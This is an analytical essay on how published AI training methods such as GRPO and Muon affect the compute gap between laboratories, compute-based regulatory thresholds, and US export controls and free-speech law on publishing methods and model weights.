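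The reported chip-hours are believable. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A University of Virginia group also calculated that DeepSeek's methods could deliver the claimed efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but it could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips (*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, 2025). Repeating the work would mean buying the same chips and rewriting DeepSeek's low-level software, which the group considered slow and expensive.

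The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $79 million for training GPT-4, about fourteen times the cost of the V3 run. GPT-4 is almost two years older than V3, and part of the cost difference comes from better chips and from methods the whole field had learned in the meantime.

### Who took up the method

Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the R1-Zero experiment at a very small scale in a project called TinyZero. The group trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, and the computing cost less than $30. A model with half a billion parameters only guessed. The group also found that PPO worked about as well as GRPO. TinyZero reproduced the effect of R1-Zero's training on one number puzzle, which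 is far short of R1's general ability.

In February 2025, DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project, used about $4,500 of reinforcement learning to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 28.8 to 43.1 per cent. The team used GRPO, but started from one of the small models DeepSeek had already distilled. The low cost therefore depended on DeepSeek's weights as well as its method, much as Alpaca's depended on earlier spending by Meta and OpenAI.

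DeepSeek's tests suggest that the weights mattered more to small developers than the training method did. Guo and colleagues applied the R1-Zero procedure to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which then solved 47 per cent of the AIME problems. A model of the same size that they distilled from R1 solved 72.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities that the base model already has, so someone with a small model gains more by training it on a strong reasoning model's answers. The published method is most useful to laboratories that already have a strong base model.

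Some large American companies also adopted GRPO. In spring 2025 NVIDIA fine-tuned its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model partly on answers from R1 and then trained it further with GRPO. Microsoft used GRPO in the last stage of training Phi-4-reasoning-plus. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they adopted GRPO.

Academic researchers extended the method to other tasks and changed its details. *DeepDiver* (2025) describes using GRPO to train models to search the open web, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an arithmetic mean in GRPO's objective with a geometric one. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that R1 might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, said other groups'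 replications showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. The replications also made it more plausible that, as DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers, the company had not needed to train R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gained little time by withholding o1's method. DeepSeek had a preview of R1 ready in November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, and had published GRPO before that. Ball infers that OpenAI's basic method was also fairly simple, and consisted of giving a good model hard problems with checkable answers and rewarding success. Rivals found out from OpenAI's announcement that models could learn to reason this way, much as other laboratories had seen from publicity about GPT-3 what a large language model could do. If DeepSeek had also kept GRPO secret, other groups could have used PPO, but they would have lacked DeepSeek's settings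 and its list of failed approaches, and might have lost some months.

The harm is harder to connect to the method. In its safety statement, DeepSeek admits that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also warns that anyone can fine-tune away the safeguards. These risks come from the released weights. Ball thought that neither R1 nor o1 was yet capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks. If GRPO led to harm indirectly, by making open-weight models stronger, its contribution would be difficult to separate from those of better chips, data and base models.

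### The dispute over chip controls

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, NVIDIA's share price fell 17 per cent. Investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips, and politicians asked whether export controls had failed. The United States had restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA then designed the H800 to stay just within the limits, and the government banned sales of that chip to China too in October 2023.

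Ball argued that R1 did not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had used chips that the first version of the rules allowed, and NVIDIA's next generation, which the rules covered, had only just begun to reach data centres. He also thought controls could never have stopped a single company from matching a particular model, since a government can restrict chips but not the discovery of algorithms. He thought the controls were meant to limit how much computing China could use to run AI for millions of people.

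In February, the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) agreed that DeepSeek still needed advanced chips, which it got through gaps and delays in export controls. But the group also thought that a shortage of chips had pushed the company to find savings that better-supplied rivals had neglected. By April, the group was warning that controls designed to keep weapons technology from countries like Iran and North Korea were not working well against the world's second-largest economy, and could lead China to innovate in ways that reduced America's advantage.

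R1 is a poor test of the export controls, because DeepSeek says it used chips bought before the loophole closed. The claim that scarcity caused the innovation is plausible for DualPipe, which helps with the H800's slow connections. It is less convincing for GRPO, since any laboratory would want to save the memory that a value model uses. By publishing its methods, DeepSeek also gave much of the benefit to American companies, which could apply the same savings to more and better chips. Keeping the methods secret would have done more to offset the controls.

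### What the first government measures addressed

The main worry among governments was that DeepSeek's app stored its users' data on servers in China, and the official U.S. response had little to do with GRPO. The Congressional Research Service lists a National Security Council review, restrictions in the House of Representatives, and bans by several agencies on using DeepSeek on government devices. Members of Congress introduced a bill in each chamber, H.R. 1121 and S. 765, to extend such a ban. Italy removed the app from Apple's and Google's stores, and Australia barred it from government devices. Running the downloaded weights on a private machine doesn't send DeepSeek any data.

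The House Select Committee on China held a hearing and in April published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, in which it accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, manipulating answers to suit the Chinese government, distilling American models and using restricted chips. The White House and the Federal Bureau of Investigation were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had bought such chips through Singapore. The University of Virginia group found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls on chips.

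| Reaction in early 2025 | What it concerned |
|---|---|
| Bans on government devices; privacy inquiries in Europe | Users' data |
| Criticism of answers about Tiananmen Square and Taiwan | Censorship |
| Warnings that R1 complied with harmful requests | Safeguards in the app and the released weights |
| Inquiries into purchases through Singapore | Chips |
| OpenAI's complaint about the use of its outputs | Training data |
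| Debate over whether efficiency had defeated export controls | The training methods, and the chips they ran on |

Only the last of these reactions dealt directly with how DeepSeek trained its models, and it was mostly about whether the methods had made chip controls less effective. DeepSeek's decision to publish them attracted much less official attention. An American rule against publication could not have prevented it, because the company was in China. The University of Virginia group observed that many commercial AI systems build on freely available academic research, and suggested that the United States reconsider its policy on open work in critical areas.

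## Muon: what a shared method is worth to a laboratory with fewer chips

The optimiser Muon came from a public contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible, whereas DeepSeek developed its methods inside a well-funded laboratory. Less than a year after Muon was published in 2024, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a modified version to train a model with a trillion parameters.

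Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, ran the contest. Entrants competed to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in the least time on eight H100 chips. They shared their code, so each attempt could build on the previous record. Jordan has said that he sees no link between how good a new optimiser's results look in a paper and whether it works, and that he trusts only speed contests. The inventor of an optimiser has little reason to tune the older method as carefully as the new one, which makes the new one look better. In a contest, earlier entrants have already tuned the older method as well as they could.

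*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimiser made the record training run 1.35 times as fast, reducing its time by about 26 per cent. It also cut the record time for training an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on one A100 chip from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

### How Muon works

Most optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum, to smooth out the noise from individual batches. AdamW, the standard choice, treats a layer's weights as a long list of separate numbers. It divides the momentum of each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon treats the weights as a matrix, W, with a momentum matrix M of the same shape. Any such matrix can be written as

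M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions at right angles to each other, U for the layer's outputs and V for its inputs. Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the momentum pushes along each pair of directions. A few singular values are usually far larger than the rest, so a step along M changes the layer almost entirely in those few directions. Muon sets all the singular values to one and takes the step

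W ← W − ηUVᵀ

where η is the step size. Every direction now gets an equally large step. The usual explanation for Muon's success is that the weak directions also contain things the model needs to learn, which ordinary steps pick up slowly. This is plausible but hard to prove.

Computing U and V exactly would be slow. Muon approximates UVᵀ using only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value is above one. It then applies the following formula five times:

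X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The formula leaves U and V alone and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. The table follows a matrix whose singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1.

| Singular value | After scaling | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
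| 0.1 | 0.00995 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

The largest value starts out a hundred times the smallest, but after five rounds all three are about 0.7. The shortfall from 1 doesn't matter much, because it is about the same factor for all three and a larger η makes up for it.

Muon stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two, so Muon also saves memory. It works only on the matrices inside the model, so developers still train the remaining weights with AdamW or a similar optimizer.

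Muon adds little arithmetic to training. For a square matrix with m rows, five rounds take about 30m³ operations, while ordinary training takes about 6m² operations per token. With B tokens in a batch, Muon therefore adds a fraction of about 5m/B, which is 0.5 per cent if m is 4,096 and B is four million. It can add a larger fraction to training time, because a big model's matrices are often spread over many chips, which must exchange the pieces before the rounds can begin. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which proposes a faster version of the procedure, notes that the computation in each Muon step grows rapidly with model size.

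### Moonshot's version

Many optimisers that work well on small models work less well on large ones. Moonshot tested Muon on larger models in early 2025 and made two changes. It added weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large in a long run. It also scaled the updates to each matrix according to its shape, so that they were about as large as AdamW's. Moonshot reported that Muon then matched AdamW with about 52 per cent of the compute, and it published the method, the code and a model with 16 billion parameters.

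Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. It is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, of which each token uses 32 billion, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Muon had sometimes made the training of large models unstable. The instability arose in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" from one by a "key" from the other, and some of these scores grew out of control.

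Moonshot's variant, MuonClip, limits the model's attention scores. If the largest score in an attention head, S, exceeds 100, the optimiser multiplies the matrices that produce that head's queries and keys by √(100/S). At a score of 400, for example, it halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot reported no sudden jumps in error during the entire training run.

Training K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. If Muon's saving in the smaller tests held at this size, AdamW would have needed 5.7 × 10²⁴. The difference comes to about 2.2 million chip-hours, or $4.5 million, at the speed and rental price DeepSeek reported for V3. Testing this directly would require training a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW, which Moonshot did not report doing.

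In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University measured smaller savings when they compared Muon and several other optimisers with AdamW, after tuning each one carefully. The best of them, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's larger saving may be partly due to how each group tuned AdamW, or to the changes Moonshot had made to Muon. It is fair to conclude that Muon saves some compute, but the estimate that it halves the compute comes from one company.

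Developers have used Muon to train some of the best open models, including Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-5, according to NVIDIA, which now supports Muon in its own training software. A company with money at stake would probably not choose an optimiser that performed worse than AdamW, but we can infer little from its choice about how much compute Muon saved.

Muon's history also shows that some published findings are harder than others for a small laboratory to reach by itself. Jordan's post gave everyone a method that fits in about a dozen lines of code, which a small laboratory could have found without help. Moonshot's report gave them the changes that made the method work in a very large run, and few small laboratories could have afforded the experiments behind those changes.

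### When a tenfold gap stays tenfold

If a method doubles what every laboratory gets from its compute, a tenfold gap between two laboratories stays tenfold, just as the group with $100 million kept its twentyfold lead over the group with $5 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this argument to the question of whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can match the leaders. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

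The ratio changes if only one laboratory uses the method. If the smaller laboratory kept such a method secret, the gap would shrink from tenfold to fivefold. Moonshot gave up that possible advantage by publishing its improvements to Muon. But if the larger laboratory already has an equally good method, publication can help the smaller one catch up by reducing the gap from twentyfold back to tenfold.

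The gap also changes if the saving depends on the size of the training run. If Muon made the smaller laboratory's runs 1.4 times as efficient and the larger one's only 1.1 times, the gap would shrink from 10 to about 7.9. But some methods save more on larger runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This may be slightly true of Muon too, since Jordan and colleagues cite a finding by the company Essential AI that it works especially well with large batches, which let a developer use more chips at once.

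In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to test how efficiency gains depend on scale. They concluded that most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Most of the other improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of computation at every size. They inferred that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models than the usual estimates imply. If they are right, the most important method published in that period helped large laboratories more than small ones.

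A laboratory with little compute could still try to invent better methods faster than its rivals. Scarcity gives it a reason to take risks, and a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are small. But Epoch AI expects laboratories with more compute to invent more, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Starting salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Jordan joined OpenAI after publishing Muon.

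Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that experiments are a weaker barrier than this implies. Barnett listed 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated the compute behind the research that introduced each one. The research for about half of them could have been done on eight H100 chips, the same equipment as in Jordan's contest. But these estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale, and for Muon that testing took the most compute.

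Copying is quicker than inventing, but large laboratories read the same papers and can copy the methods too. A follower that understands a rival's method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. If published methods were enough, they could skip many of those experiments.

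Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a laboratory's compute go several times further, though not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, partly through distillation. The gains vary by task. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on a standard mathematics test (83.9 per cent against 97.3) but less than half on graduate-level science questions (33.8 against 71.5).

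### How much compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, tries to separate the effects of compute and method statistically. Its data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If y is a model's score as a fraction and c its training compute, the equation is

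ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures what all developers gained over time from shared progress. The developer term measures what one company does consistently better than others, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The remainder covers everything particular to one model. They find that ten times more compute raises the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

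At the frontier, compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made compute only 7.5 times as effective. These figures support the view that a laboratory cannot stay ahead for long through better methods alone.

Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Efficiency varies widely between companies and among models from the same company. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times as much compute as one near the top to get the same score. DeepSeek, often praised for its efficiency, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers used for comparison, while Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient.

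Microsoft's figure may partly reflect someone else's compute, not just a better method. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute as 6ND, which counts only the training of the model itself. If a company trains a small model on text written by a large one, the small model's figure leaves out the large model's compute.

The study's conclusion about the frontier may also be going out of date. Its data end in March 2025, before companies had put much of their compute into reinforcement learning. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less compute for pretraining (the initial training on text) than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The article attributes the drop to a shortage of chips and to newly discovered, more efficient ways to improve a model, and says researchers expected pretraining to grow again.

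### Why estimates of yearly progress range from 3 to 60

The threefold estimate that Barnett uses comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). Other estimates go as high as sixtyfold. Mertens and colleagues found that one dataset produces almost the whole range of estimates, which helps explain the disagreement.

Their figure for shared progress, 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, is about 3.5 times per year. They also looked for the smallest model that could reach a low fixed score of 15 per cent, corrected for lucky guesses. Between January 2023 and the end of the data, the compute needed for that score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. The last column of the table shows how long each rate takes to cut the compute requirement tenfold.

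| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models | 3 times | 25 months |
| Progress shared by all developers | 3.5 times | 22 months |
| Smallest model from a major developer to reach a low score | 6 times | 15 months |
| Smallest model from any developer to reach the same score | 60 times | 7 months |

The yearly figures in the last three rows assume steady progress over the period. The first two rows describe a typical model, and the last two describe the most efficient one available, whose score may be due to distillation or to training aimed at that kind of test. Shared progress also varied by subject. Over the same period, it was 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

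The right rate depends on the question. A figure near three is better for estimating how quickly ordinary developers are improving. The higher figures are more relevant to a regulator worried about the first small group to reach a dangerous level of skill in one subject. But those figures come from an easy test, so they don't show that the compute needed for advanced abilities is falling sixtyfold every year.

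### How far behind open models are

A laboratory whose compute stays at a fixed fraction of the leader's trails the leader by a constant delay. Suppose every laboratory's training compute grows fivefold per year, as the compute of the largest runs recently has, and shared methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold per year, and a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present position in log 10 / log 15 years, or about ten months. Without the gains in efficiency, it would take 17 months. Shared methods can therefore shorten the follower's delay even though the leader still has ten times the compute.

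Measured delays are somewhat shorter than ten months. Nobel and colleagues cited an estimate of about three months for open models. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had widened. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories, which make many of the best open models, six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders closely.

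On that estimate, following the leading laboratories saves about seven months. That figure includes gains from published research, distillation, stolen secrets, conversations at parties and the reuse of efficiency gains that American companies have already proven. The share due to published research is unknown, and some of the published methods, such as GRPO, came from China.

The lag could grow if American companies build larger data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. It also depends on whether companies keep releasing weights. Epoch AI notes that Baidu turned to open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving away from them.

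### What happens to compute thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define the most advanced models. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take a tenth of that in 25 months.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less. He attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms.

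Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In his example, Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods saved a factor of three, so an equally good model would now need 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a model trained with compute right at the threshold could, within a year, match one trained with well above it.

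Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The company has some reason to exaggerate its efficiency, which impresses investors and customers. But since June it has argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, the level the European Union already uses, and McCandlish expected that change to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'. This makes exaggeration less likely, since companies rarely make up arguments for regulating themselves.

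If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would restore the original coverage for about two years. If it improves sixfold, the threshold would do so for only 15 months. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more developers whose models are ordinary for their time.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, went further than McCandlish. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer could remain at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. This makes his claim easier to reconcile with the evidence that compute decides who leads, since a rich laboratory may use its extra compute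 for thousands of experiments, which do not count towards a threshold for single training runs.

One alternative is to measure the model directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed comparing models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A better optimiser lowers the loss at a given amount of compute, so a limit based on loss would account for a method like Muon.

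In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan wants to combine loss with tests of finished models, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and inspectors who work inside the companies.

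This erosion did not depend on publication, since Anthropic keeps its training methods private and its models still fell below the threshold. Publication affects who else can do the same. backslashN raised this problem for Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement under which developers would make their algorithmic advances public. Its designers considered publication safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances. If a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors have to monitor many more clusters, and anyone who owns a cluster they miss can use the published methods.

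## How the United States has treated published methods and open models

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its export law does not cover published training methods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces that law, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information for developing, producing or using a product. Exporters need a licence to send some of these items to some countries. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export.

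### The published exclusion

As it stood in August 2026, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website, presenting it at an open conference or placing it in a public library is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organisers, provided the researcher intends it to become public if it is accepted.

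Published information does not need an American export licence, no matter how useful it is or who will use it. Once Keller Jordan had put Muon's code on the internet, Moonshot AI could read it, modify it and train a trillion-parameter model with it without a licence. The same applies to Microsoft's LoRA paper and code.

It is less clear whether partial releases count as publication. Meta gave the weights of OPT-175B only to researchers whose applications it approved. Because Meta controlled who could have them, those weights were probably not published under the wording of the exclusion. OpenAI's private sharing of the larger GPT-2 models with selected partners probably would not have counted as publication either.

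A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts some work that is not yet public from export controls. The work must come from fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish, and must not have accepted restrictions on the work for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that meets these conditions can discuss an unfinished optimiser with a Chinese doctoral student without an export licence.

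The exemption covers the results of research but not controlled material used in it. If a company lent a university the secret weights of a controlled model, the weights would remain controlled even if the university planned to publish its findings.

Research keeps the exemption even if a university briefly delays a paper to protect a patent, or a sponsor checks that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. It also keeps the exemption if researchers voluntarily submit it for government review and then publish in line with the result.

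But once an institution decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. If a laboratory followed the Partnership on AI's advice, reviewed a new training method and decided it was too risky to publish, that decision could therefore bring the method under export control. The control would end if the laboratory later posted the method online, because published methods are not subject to the EAR.

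An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does not always need a licence. The requirement also depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS has written a classification for the weights of advanced models, but it does not cover the methods used to train them.

The EAR's exclusion for published material has two exceptions: some encryption software, and files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Both exceptions apply to things a machine can run, so they don't cover a written explanation of how a cipher works.

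### The Bernstein case

The exception for encryption software is what remains of a much broader control. In the early 1990s the State Department regulated encryption as a munition, and putting an encryption program on the internet legally counted as an export that could lead to a long prison sentence. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) recounts how the mathematician Daniel Bernstein spent three years arguing with the government about whether he could freely distribute a simple encryption program online. He sued in 1995, claiming that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

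According to Bernstein's history of the case, at cr.yp.to, a district court found the State Department's regulations unconstitutional in December 1996. The government then moved control of encryption to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and in August 1997 the same court found those unconstitutional too. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

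On 6 May 1999 a divided three-judge panel upheld Bernstein's victory. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel held that the export controls violated the First Amendment when applied to encryption source code (the form of a program that programmers write and read). It also held that a court could not separate these controls from those on other encryption products, so the ruling threatened those as well. The department asked for a rehearing in June.

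In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit granted this request on 30 September. It ordered a larger group of its judges to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before the rehearing, the government added a large exception to its encryption rules, and the case went back to the district court. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to use the remaining rules to prosecute cryptographers engaged in legitimate research. A year later the judge dismissed the case as unripe, meaning that no dispute was pressing enough for her to decide. She told Bernstein that he could return if there was a serious threat of enforcement.

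This is why the case left no final appellate ruling. The only appellate opinion in Bernstein's favour has had no binding force since the court withdrew it, and the district court's decisions do not bind other courts. Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government had repeatedly changed the regulations to thwart him. The lawsuits still succeeded in practice, because they helped force the government to loosen its controls. But a future government could restrict publication, back down when a researcher sued, and leave the constitutional question open again.

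The Sixth Circuit set a firmer precedent in a separate encryption case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), when it held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. It sent the question of whether the export rules were valid back to the trial court, because the government had changed them during this case too.

### Are weights speech?

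No court has settled whether the same protection extends to model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

People who think weights are speech can cite the encryption cases. The Sixth Circuit protected source code even though it, like weights, makes a machine do something. A developer who publishes weights also shares a research result, and other researchers learn from it, especially when they study how a model works internally. Requiring a licence before publication would also be a prior restraint, which American courts treat with more suspicion than a penalty after the fact.

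The argument against treating weights as protected speech is that people can read source code but not weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which would fill about 134 million pages if printed at 5,000 numbers to a page. An optimiser chose the numbers, and no engineer could say what idea any one of them expresses. The Sixth Circuit protected code because programmers use it to communicate with each other, and that reasoning fits weights poorly. A government that restricts weights is also usually worried about what the model can do, not about any opinion the developer wants to spread.

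Even if weights are speech, the government might still be able to regulate them. Courts often allow it to regulate something that is partly speech and partly a working tool, if the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The Sixth Circuit thought this kind of test was right for encryption code. A narrow rule for a model that gave real help in building biological weapons might pass the test, while a broad ban on releasing large models might not.

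The protections that Vagle wants would matter in such a case. American courts have long expected them in licensing systems that affect speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to defend a refusal and to bear the burden of proof. Export licensing does not include these safeguards by default. If the danger were real and easy to show, the government could meet these requirements with little difficulty. They would also make it harder to refuse a licence for political reasons.

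Training methods have a much stronger claim to protection than weights. The paper that introduced GRPO is ordinary scientific writing, with sentences, equations and experimental results. A judge could hold that weights are a machine component and still strike down a rule against publishing such a paper. The code for Muon is about a dozen lines long and close to what the Sixth Circuit had in mind. Arguments for restricting weights therefore do not automatically apply to methods, even if both make the same capability cheaper.

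### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new classification, 4E091, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The classification covers the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Exporting these weights to any country requires a licence, which BIS would presume it should refuse.

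BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany. They may send the weights to most countries without a licence if the recipient takes specified security measures. The rule also covers some foreign developers' weights, because those developers train on chips made with American technology.

BIS said it controlled weights because they are easy to copy and to strip of safeguards, while producing a new set takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work. It observed that architectures and supporting code, by contrast, are often "publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering". BIS assumed that methods would spread and tried to control the two things a reader of a published method would still lack, the finished weights and the chips to make new ones.

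Published weights are exempt from 4E091. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It attributed the gap partly to open models using less compute and partly to "proprietary algorithmic advances" that let closed developers get more from the same compute. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". BIS therefore recognised that secret training methods gave the leading companies part of their advantage, but it did nothing to stop those companies from publishing them.

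*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the control also exempts any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. But it also means that each stronger open model, including one published in China, can exempt closed American models from the control.

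Better training methods also reduce the number of models that 4E091 covers, because the control applies only above a compute threshold. If Sam McCandlish is right about how little compute Anthropic's 2026 models took, 4E091 would not cover most of them even if the government enforced it. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared.

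The other half of the diffusion rule restricted chips, and the effect of published methods on that restriction is easy to calculate. BIS limited how much computing power approved companies outside the partner countries could install, so that their clusters would be about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. The limit for a company in one country triples between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so a cluster that is a year behind has a third of the leader's computing power.

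Suppose that this growth continues and that training methods also become three times as efficient each year. If everyone publishes, the follower has current methods and a cluster one year behind the leader's. Its effective compute then grows ninefold per year, and it reaches the leader's present position in log 3 / log 9 years, or six months. If its methods were also a year old, it would need 12 months. On these assumptions, publication halves the delay that BIS intended the chip limits to create.

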